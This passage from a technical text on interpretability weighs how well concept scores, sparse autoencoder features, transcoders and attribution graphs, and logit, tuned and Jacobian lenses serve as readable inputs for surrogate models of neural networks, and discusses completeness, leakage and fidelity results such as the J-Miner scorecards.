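Completeness can rise unevenly as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that outputs yes when an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. With three concepts, someone who knows only two of them can predict the output with just 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, because it still depends on the third. The completeness of two concepts is therefore (50 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0, and the completeness of all three is 1. An analyst who tests two good concepts and gets a completeness of 0 could wrongly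 discard both. Yeh and colleagues add that TCAV might also miss such concepts, since each raises the network's score for yes in some images and lowers it in others.

The score compares accuracies, so even a completeness of 1 does not guarantee high fidelity.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the network's outputs directly. They consider methods that turn activations into concepts and then reconstruct the activations from them. If a change of size r in the activations can change the output by at most L·r, then

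smallest possible output error ≤ output error after reconstruction ≤ L × reconstruction error

The errors here are root-mean-square values, and the smallest possible output error is that of the best possible prediction from the concepts. With L = 2 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the network's outputs can be predicted from the concepts with an error of at most 0.2. An analyst can calculate this bound without searching for the best surrogate. But the bound holds for any representation that reconstructs the activations, including an exact copy of the activations with a made-up name for each unit. It shows that the concepts contain enough information to predict the outputs this accurately, but whether people can understand the concepts needs separate evidence.

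### What else is in a concept score?

A concept score is usually a graded number, and it can carry information that its name does not mention. Researchers call this leakage. The two-unit layer that stores dogs, bicycles and lamps in three overlapping directions shows how it arises. Suppose a linear surrogate receives only the readings for "bicycle" and "lamp". A photograph of a dog alone gives −1/2 for both. Because the three directions add up to zero, the missing reading is always

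dog = −(bicycle + lamp)

So the surrogate can detect dogs perfectly from two inputs that supposedly concern other objects. Someone who read its weights would conclude that the network recognises a dog by the absence of bicycles and lamps.

If a network's last hidden layer has 512 units, then raw scores along 512 linearly independent directions determine all its activations. A linear surrogate that takes these scores as inputs can reproduce the network's class scores exactly, so its fidelity is 100% even if the directions are random and their names, picked from a dictionary, are all false.

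*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage in a trained bottleneck model. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The test images contained neither digit. A model that used the concepts as named could only guess, but this one was right about 69% of the time. Some digits that are not 4s look slightly more like a 4 than others do, and the small differences in their scores help to identify them. Hinton and colleagues' student network learned about the digit 3 from the same kind of information, in the probabilities its teacher gave for images of other digits.

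How much information can leak depends on what the final part of the model receives. Kůr and colleagues distinguish models that pass on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept from concept embedding models, which can pass on a list of numbers per concept. The list can retain predictive information that the concept's score lacks. Even a single score between 0 and 1 can carry the differences that revealed which digits were odd and which were even.

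An analyst can stop most of this by rounding each score to yes or no before it reaches the surrogate. In the two-unit layer, a photograph of a dog would then give "no bicycle, no lamp", the same as an empty photograph. The surrogate could no longer detect dogs, and the drop in its fidelity would show how much of the earlier agreement depended on something other than the named concepts. A tree over graded scores can have the same problem, because the test "striped above 0.97" may separate two kinds of striped animal by a property unrelated to stripes.

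### Language models as a source of concepts

Labeling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. In the bird experiment, CME used 15 labeled photographs per species, or 3,000 in all. Each had labels for 112 concepts, for a total of 336,000 labels. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to avoid most of this work. In designs such as Label-free CBM and LaBo, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and a program that compares images with text helps score them.

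Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) extended this to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For each class, such as positive reviews, they asked ChatGPT for concepts that texts of that class might contain. They then scored each training text on each concept by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, so nobody had to label texts by hand.

This saves labour, but I know of no reason why it should reduce leakage.

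Kůr and colleagues class both Label-free CBM and LaBo with the concept embedding models, because the final part of each receives raw concept scores, not only whether each concept is present. Concepts that are easy to generate can even make leakage worse. A language model can propose thousands of them, and once there are as many independent scores as units, the concept names no longer limit what a linear model can compute from the scores.

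The method of Sun and colleagues can also leak class information in another way. To correct doubtful scores, they set a concept's score to zero in training whenever ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a class other than the text's own. A positive review then scores above zero only on concepts from the "positive" list, whatever the review says. This correction made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the concept scores reflect the class. A review that praises the acting but condemns the plot should score high on "weak plot" even if its overall verdict is positive.

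### Predictive features without names

A language model can propose only concepts that words can describe, but networks also use patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that networks use such patterns in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number f(x) to each image x. With two classes labeled y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

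Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes.

1. Take each training photograph and choose one of the classes at random, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", and train a new network on the whole collection of such photographs.
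4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new labels look random to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned from the slight changes, so the patterns in those changes must also occur in real photographs of cats. In a second version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned to rely on the visible objects would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right.

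Such patterns are a harder case than AlphaZero's chess concepts, because the grandmasters could see the positions they studied, but a reader who looks at two versions of the photograph sees the same dog. A program could detect the pattern and pass the result to a surrogate, but the reader would not know from the pattern's name what to look for.

A network's reliance on non-robust features, which are patterns people cannot see, may limit the fidelity of any surrogate that uses only named concepts. How much depends on the network and the test images. Training a network to resist small changes to its input makes it rely less on these features. On ordinary photographs, a cat's ears and the invisible pattern usually indicate the same class, so a surrogate that tests for ears may agree with the network almost every time. But if someone alters only the pattern, the network changes its answer and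 the surrogate does not.

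## Can sparse features found inside a network serve as the inputs?

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts chosen in advance, as a concept model does. It searches a layer's activations for recurring directions, and people or language models name them afterwards. If the names are right, a surrogate can check for "bicycle" instead of checking whether unit 2 is above 0.5.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

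A sparse autoencoder is a small network. Engineers train it on a large collection of activations from one layer of the network under study, whose weights stay fixed. Its dictionary holds m features, usually many more than the layer has units. The autoencoder processes each list of activations x as follows.

1. The encoder gives each feature j a strength fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·x + bⱼ), where eⱼ is a list of learned weights and bⱼ a bias.
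2. A sparsity rule leaves only a few strengths above zero. Some designs penalise large strengths during training, while others keep the k largest and set the rest to 0.
3. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction dⱼ and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x′ = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ.

In designs with a penalty, training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

where |x − x′|² is the reconstruction error and λ sets how much sparsity counts against it. Engineers keep the directions at length 1, because the program could otherwise evade the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with long directions.

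The two-unit layer that stores dogs, bicycles and lamps in superposition shows why sparsity matters. A photograph of a bicycle produces the activations (−1/2, √3/2). If the dictionary contains the three objects' directions, the strengths (0, 1, 0) reconstruct these activations exactly. But so do (1, 2, 1) and (5, 6, 5), because the three directions add up to zero. The sparsity penalties are λ, 4λ and 16λ, so training favours (0, 1, 0), which uses only the bicycle direction.

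### From a direction to a name

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, so its features have to be named. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues named features mainly by reading the snippets of text that activate them most strongly and some that activate them weakly. They also looked at which tokens (words or pieces of words) each feature makes the model more likely to write. Features in early layers often respond to one word and features in late layers often make one more likely, so both are easy to name, but those in middle layers are more abstract. The researchers sometimes started from a language model's suggestion, but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

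*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a method for automatically describing a set of tokens, such as those that activate a feature. The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 receives 30 tokens from the set and 30 from outside it, and writes a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". It can also answer that there is no clear pattern. In a separate query, it receives only the rule and some new tokens, and picks the tokens that satisfy the rule. The rule's score is the F1 score of these picks. The tokens outside the set match those inside it in length and frequency, so a rule cannot score well by describing length or frequency.

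The choice of test tokens can make an overly broad name for a feature look accurate. Suppose a feature responds to 1% of tokens, and its proposed name fits all of these and a tenth of the rest. In a test with 100 tokens that activate the feature and 100 that don't, the name fits 100 tokens correctly and 10 incorrectly, for an F1 of 0.95. Among 10,000 tokens in their natural proportions, it fits 100 correctly and 990 incorrectly, and the F1 falls to 0.17. *A Geometric View* notes this bias towards broad rules and scores its rules about letters on the whole test vocabulary instead.

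Names based on activating examples can also be wrong in ways that matter for a surrogate. Ameisen and colleagues could check some of theirs completely, because they ran their model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had labeled it a detector of sums that end in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the text. A reader given that label would wrongly expect the feature to respond to 47 + 28, and would misapply any rule that used it. The researchers made many mistakes of this kind, and they expect labels to be less reliable in areas less orderly than arithmetic.

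A feature that seems to represent "reasoning" might respond only to words such as "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests for this by injecting tokens into text and by having a language model try to falsify the proposed interpretation.

### A surrogate with sixteen sparse features

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fitted a surrogate directly to sparse features. The networks they imitated were copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, each fine-tuned for one yes/no task such as whether a comment is toxic. For each task they trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. They counted a feature as present in a text if, anywhere in the text, it reached half of its highest strength in the training data. They then kept the 16 features whose presence differed most between the network's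 "yes" and "no" texts, and fitted a linear scorecard to the network's answers:

score = b + w₁c₁ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Here cⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 otherwise, and a positive score means yes. The table shows fidelity on 600 new texts per task. For comparison, it also shows the fidelity of a scorecard built the same way from 16 words in the text, and of always giving the network's more common answer.

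| Task | Always the same answer | 16 words | 16 sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 93.3% |
| Formal writing | 51.5% | 78.7% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.7% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 94.0% |

Sixteen features are few enough for a person to add up, and they reproduce far more of the network's answers than 16 words do. But Gao and colleagues didn't name the features, so the scorecard is as uninformative as the loan tree without its names. Its fidelity averaged 91.7%, less than a point above the 90.8% they got by reading the activations directly in the model's own vocabulary, which requires no dictionary. On sentiment, the dictionary's fidelity was 4.5 points lower than that of the direct reading.

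Some of the 16 features may just repeat the network's answer. The autoencoders cover layers 14 to 22, and from layer 15 onwards the final answer can be read from the activations at the end of the prompt for at least 95% of texts. The autoencoders use activations from the text itself, where the answer may be less settled, but one of their features could still mean little more than "about to answer toxic". Gao and colleagues could exclude the names of the classes when they used vocabulary words as inputs, but they could not do the same with features that had no names.

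### The dictionary affects the features

The sparsity penalty favors features narrower than the concepts people have in mind. In the two-unit layer, a dog beside a bicycle produces the activations (1/2, √3/2). Describing them as "dog" plus "bicycle" incurs a penalty of 2λ, but using a fourth direction that stands for the pair incurs only λ. A larger dictionary can include such a direction. If it does, the "dog" feature is inactive in photographs that contain both a dog and a bicycle, so checking whether the feature is active no longer shows whether a photograph contains a dog.

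Researchers use "splitting" for the division of a concept into narrower features and "absorption" for the gaps this leaves in the broader feature. The result can be a feature that Ameisen and colleagues describe as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary has broader features but captures less of what the model computes.

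A surrogate can partly work around splitting by joining features with "or". *A Geometric View* allows up to 11 features to represent a single letter, and TREPAN's m-of-n tests could express this as "at least 1 of these 11". But someone still has to find the features that belong together. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand, and report that no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. They see more promise in dictionaries with several levels, where a broad feature and its narrower versions can coexist.

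Training also starts from random numbers, and different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites a paper on this problem titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. A good surrogate is still possible, because two different lists of readable features could both support one. But an auditor cannot conclude that a network ignores a concept just because one dictionary has no feature for it.

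*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a paper titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it may still produce similar activations whenever the word "Monday" appears, so a sparse autoencoder could find a readable "Monday" feature in it. A readable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the output.

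Ameisen and colleagues themselves list poor performance on classification and steering (pushing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction) among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites work under the heading "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". A defender can reply that a concept model has the advantage when people already know which concept they want, and that a dictionary is more useful for finding concepts nobody has listed. This reply is weaker against the scorecards of Gao and colleagues, because the vocabulary readout didn't need a list of concepts either.

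### What the reconstruction loses

A reconstruction x′ is rarely identical to x. To measure the damage, researchers put x′ into the network in place of x and let the later layers run as usual. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use such substitutions to derive a bound on the original model's average loss, its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability:

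loss of the model ≤ loss with the reconstruction + ε + Δη

The reconstruction here uses only features that were active on an earlier set of texts. ε is the average change in loss that the full reconstruction causes, η is the share of new texts that need a feature outside the earlier set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Estimates of these quantities from a sample include an added margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

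Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the bound as informative if it is lower than the loss of a guesser that gives every token the same probability. The bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met this requirement, but it is a modest one. With 50,000 possible tokens, such a guesser has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a reconstruction could make a model much worse and still pass. Like accuracy, a bound on loss also doesn't measure fidelity. They do not address whether people understand the features.

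The damage depends on the layer. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave better bounds, because the reconstructions were more accurate there and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made much less difference.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) tests how a model's output changes when a sparse substitute replaces part of one layer. It gives the model the first four words of each of 512 texts and counts how many of the 32-token continuations stay identical after the replacement. The paper's own design, a mixture of decoders, preserved the continuations far better than the sparse designs it was compared with. Some of the damage therefore comes from the substitute's design rather than from sparsity itself.

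### Transcoders and the replacement model

Even a perfect dictionary for every layer would describe only what the network represents at each stage, not how it computes each stage from the one before. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of hidden units that processes each position separately. A feature before the MLP can affect a feature after it through thousands of these units at once.

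In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way round this. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the MLP's hidden units. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the input at layer l, the feature strengths aˡ and the predicted MLP output ŷˡ are

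aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹→ˡa¹ + D²→ˡa² + … + Dˡ→ˡaˡ

JumpReLU keeps totals above a learned threshold and sets the rest to 0. E and D are tables of encoder and decoder weights. Training minimises the squared errors |ŷˡ − yˡ|², where yˡ is the true MLP output, plus a penalty based on the tanh curve. This curve levels off, so strong features are penalised only slightly more than moderate ones, and the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active.

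With a trained transcoder, the researchers can build two versions of the model.

| Part of the network | Full replacement model | Local replacement model, for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | The transcoder's predictions | The transcoder's predictions plus their errors on this prompt |
| Attention | Runs as usual | Fixed at the pattern the original model used on this prompt |
| Scaling factors that normalise activations | Computed as usual | Fixed at their values on this prompt |

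The full replacement model is a kind of global surrogate, so its fidelity matters. With 10 million features, it predicted the same next token as an 18-layer research model on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Errors in the replacement model build up from layer to layer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer matched the original model less often.

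The local version reproduces the original model's output exactly, regardless of how good the features are. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version preserves the original MLP outputs by adding the reconstruction error back. Even if the features predicted nothing, the error terms would supply the full MLP outputs, and the model's output would still match.

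### An attribution graph for one prompt

The local replacement model allows the researchers to draw an attribution graph, which traces how the prompt led to one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge = strength of the source feature × weight from source to target

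The edges leading into a feature sum to its value before the threshold is applied. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them.

In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features computes that the sum ends in 5, and others estimate its size. Together they promote 95. To check this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final digit 6 in the original model, which then answered 98. That answer keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the graph is only roughly right.

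A graph can contain millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, typically leaving about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Completeness, one measure of what pruning loses, is here the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

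People then group and name the nodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one. They simplify the published diagrams further.

### Does the replacement work the way the network does?

Two models can give the same answer through different computations, so Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not reduce this divergence, and the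 size of the effects became less accurate.

Cross-layer transcoders can leave out intermediate steps in a network's computation. Suppose feature A activates B in an early layer and B activates C in a later one. A cross-layer feature for A can write directly to the later layer, so the graph shows A leading straight to C. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings are known. Common sparsity penalties favour the shortcut in that model because it needs fewer active features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

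Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating one another in turn, but the cross-layer graph omitted this. They accept the risk because shorter paths are easier to read, and the average path in the cross-layer graph had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research.

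Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that tools like these have a more basic problem. Their approximation errors confound the explanations, and their dictionaries are too large to run efficiently inside a deployed model. Yang would build readable checkpoints into the model itself, like a concept bottleneck but at several points in the computation. An auditor of an existing network cannot do this, and Yang concedes that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general language model.

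### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph is a local surrogate, like a LIME explanation, but its inputs are better suited to a global surrogate than LIME's are. A dictionary feature has the same definition for every prompt, unlike a patch in LIME, so the dictionary supplies a single feature map φ. But attribution graphs don't provide a single readable rule h, because the attention patterns, error terms and active features all change with the prompt. A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the output depends on one feature having suppressed another.

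Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts. The direct weight V between two features is the same for every text, but many large weights join features that are never active together and so have no effect. They therefore adjusted each weight by how the strengths of the source, aₛ, and the target, aₜ, vary together:

adjusted weight = V × average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ)

If the two features never occur together, the result is 0. This removed many unrelated connections for a feature that promotes the names of games, but it also hides cases where one feature prevents another from activating, since those two are rarely active together. Most connections made sense on two-digit addition, where the researchers studied only the features relevant to the task. Elsewhere, they found the connections mostly hard to understand.

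The connections also leave attention unexplained. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to write the attention part as rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head (a unit of the attention part) in GPT-2 small, and described each of the autoencoder's features in terms of sparse features that go into the head. For example, one feature in the first layer activates mainly when "then" follows an earlier "If". Their program predicts that a feature is active if any of that feature's rules matches the text.

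About 100 such rules describe most of the features well, though the fit is worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that did not activate it at all. The rules also predict whether a feature is active, not what the model writes, so a surrogate for the whole model would need to chain together long lists of rules across every layer.

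The rules do show what suppresses a feature, which lists of activating examples tend to miss. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" may promote "English", while "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Friedman and colleagues found this kind of suppression in more than a quarter of first-layer features. Someone who names a feature from the texts that activate it will rarely see these exceptions, because the feature is weak or inactive where they occur.

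## Can a language model's own vocabulary name the inputs?

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a language model already has names for some of its directions, because it must turn activations into words in order to write. It takes the last layer's activations h, rescales them, and multiplies them by a table U that has one row for each token in its vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(h)

A language model applies a formula to its last layer's activations to give each token a score, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same formula to activations from an earlier layer. This requires no training and gives a ranked list of words for every layer and every position in the text. It can work because each transformer layer adds to the main stream of activations instead of replacing it, so the activations in a middle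 layer may already resemble those in the last.

A language model's intermediate representations often don't resemble its final-layer ones enough for the logit lens to decode them into words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens doesn't give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, its output is hard to interpret, because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is a drawback for a surrogate model, because an input that already predicts the network's answer explains little about how the network reached it.

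### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct the readout by measuring what the later layers do with the activations. A small change at layer ℓ and position t alters the last layer's activations at that position and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many texts and use the average in the readout:

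J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

scores = U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Suppose each layer has two units, and the last layer maps the first to "amazing" and the second to "bad". If a middle layer has activations (2, 1), the logit lens ranks "amazing" first. But if the later layers swap the two units on average, J_ℓ turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens ranks "bad" first. The rescaling doesn't change the order here. Without J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens formula is the same as the logit lens.

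The Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that context. Averaging over prompts keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word, now or later. The researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten were enough to outperform the two older lenses. On a question that requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from about two fifths of the way through the model.

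There is also some evidence that the activations these words describe help cause the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. When they swapped the activations' components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

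Some readouts still don't work as names. Each direction corresponds to a single token, so "blackmail", which is more than one token, appears only as "black". Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and even in the middle layers the top words sometimes make no sense.

### A surrogate written in the classifier's own words

Gao and colleagues' method, J-Miner, uses the Jacobian lens to build a global surrogate of a fine-tuned classifier. They applied it mainly to the same small Qwen classifiers that they also imitated with sparse features. Before running J-Miner on a classifier, they computed its average Jacobians on 1,000 Wikipedia passages unrelated to the classifier's task.

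1. At every position in a text, and in each of the last ten layers, take the three highest-scoring tokens. Drop very short fragments and words that name the task or its answers, such as "positive" and "negative".
2. Count a word as present in the text if it turns up anywhere among these readings. Each word v thus becomes a variable cᵥ that is 1 or 0.
3. Discard words present in fewer than 3% of the texts. Rank the others by their trigger-rate gap, Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|, where π₁(v) is the share of texts the classifier answers "yes" to in which v is present, and π₀(v) is the same share for "no".
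4. Keep the K words with the largest gaps, and fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answers from them.

If "amazing" is present in 60% of the texts that a classifier labels positive and 10% of those it labels negative, the gap Δ is 0.5. The rule "positive if amazing is present" is right for 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, so its average accuracy is 75%. In general, the best rule with one variable has an average accuracy of ½ + ½Δ.

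The program fits two kinds of rules. The first is a Boolean rule, which combines at most five conditions with AND and OR, and a condition may require a word to be absent. The second is a scorecard like the one built from sparse features, where a positive total means yes.

One of the sentiment texts reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens finds "bad" in the classifier's activations, but also "worse" and "amazing", neither of which is in the text. "Amazing" comes from "soooo". In the scorecard, "amazing" counts towards a positive verdict, but "bad" and "worse" count more heavily against it, for a total of −2.255. The Boolean rule predicts "positive" only if "bad" and "worse" are both absent. Both rules therefore predict "negative", as the classifier does.

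### How few words are enough?

A reader would like the shortest rule that agrees with the classifier well enough, but finding it is NP-hard, and so probably slow in some cases. Gao and colleagues prove this by showing that any program that finds this rule could also solve set cover, a well-known hard problem. The task in set cover is to choose the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item on a list.

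We can turn that into a problem about rules by creating one text for each item, which the classifier labels "yes", and one extra text, which it labels "no". We also create one word for each set and put it only in the texts whose items belong to that set. If a rule matches the classifier on every text, each "yes" text must contain at least one of the rule's words, or the rule would give it the same label as the extra text. The sets for those words therefore cover every item. Any cover also gives a perfect rule, which labels a text "yes" if it contains any of the chosen words. So the smallest rule has as many words as the smallest cover has sets.

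J-Miner avoids the search by taking the words with the largest gaps, which seems to reduce agreement only slightly. With two words, its scorecards matched 81.1% of the classifiers' decisions on average, against 82.1% for the best pairs, which the researchers found by trying every pair. The exhaustive search also let them prove that 90% agreement on the texts used for fitting requires at least one word for spam, two for toxic comments and three for formal writing. J-Miner's rules reached 90% with those same numbers of words.

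### Internal words against words in the text

The table shows fidelity on new texts. The last column is for the same kind of scorecard built from 16 words in the text.

| Task | 1 internal word | Boolean rule, up to 5 conditions | 16 internal words | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formal writing | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
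| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

Always giving the classifier's more common answer would score about 54% on average, so even one internal word is quite informative. The Boolean rules are nearly as faithful as the scorecards and much easier to understand. Words from the text score lower than internal words even when more of them are used. On the five tasks other than sarcasm, which has too few common words for the comparison, 32 words from the text reach 74.6%, compared with 91.6% for 16 internal words.

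The comparison is uneven, though, because a word in the text is a raw input, while an internal word is computed by at least fourteen layers of the classifier itself. Much of the complexity has moved from the rule into the feature map φ. For spam, the rule based on the text is only six points less faithful, and the meaning of its inputs is clear, so an auditor might well prefer it.

The scorecards agree with the classifiers less often on texts the classifiers get wrong, which is where an auditor most needs agreement. The classifiers misclassified 281 of the test texts, and the scorecards reproduced only 66.2% of these mistakes. Scorecards based on words in the text reproduced 50.9%. Scorecards that used the same internal words but had their weights fitted to the true labels still reproduced 63.7%. So the scorecards' ability to reproduce the classifiers' mistakes comes mostly from the inputs,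 and the weights add little.

The advantage over words in the text shrinks when there are more than two classes. On requests to a voice assistant, the scorecards reached 99.3% with three classes, compared with 98.0% for words in the text, and 86.3% with seven classes, compared with 81.7%. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labeled for hate speech, they reached 66.0%, compared with 65.3%. Gao and colleagues repeated four of the yes/no tasks on five other small models, including versions of Gemma and Llama, and the internal words outperformed the words in the text every time, by at least 11.5 points.

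### What does "amazing" mean in a rule?

The names are less informative than they look. On average, a variable's word occurs in the text only 9.8% of the times the variable is on. When the researchers refitted the scorecards using only the times the word was absent, average fidelity was 88.6%, almost the same as before. Using only the times the word was present, it was 63.3%, lower than with ordinary words from the text.

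Gao and colleagues warn that a variable's name refers to an event in the readout, not to the word's usual meaning. "Amazing" is on if that token ranks among the top three at some position in some layer. A text of 30 tokens has up to 900 readings, so a variable can be on because its token ranked third in just one of them. The condition "not bad" means only that "bad" never ranked in the top three. In the Twilight example, the variable may record emphasis more than praise, since it responded to "soooo". A reader who takes it for praise would think the classifier had misinterpreted the sentence.

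A surrogate is informative only if readers know, or can learn, what its features respond to. To test this, one could give people the 16 variable names and some new texts, and ask which variables are on for each text. Nobody has reported such a test for J-Miner. The researchers did train a small text model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone. On average it got 3.7 of them wrong per text, and it got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts. People who have only the names would probably find the task even harder.

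As with the loan tree, fidelity doesn't measure whether the inputs have readable names. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried sparse features, the Jacobian lens averaged 89.9% fidelity, slightly less than either the sparse features or the plain logit lens, but it was the only one of the three that came with readable names. Of the 64 variables from the logit lens, only 24 had complete English words as names. Another 29 had tokens in other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, and 11 had fragments such as "erci" and "lessly". With the Jacobian lens, 63 of the 64 names were English words.

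### Deleting the words behind a reading

A reading such as "amazing" at "soooo" might have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. To check, Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total for each text and deleted the words at the positions where the lens had found it. If "hate" had counted towards "toxic", deleting those words should lower the classifier's score. For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words.

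In one comment, the lens found "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13, which flipped its answer from toxic to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the answer unchanged.

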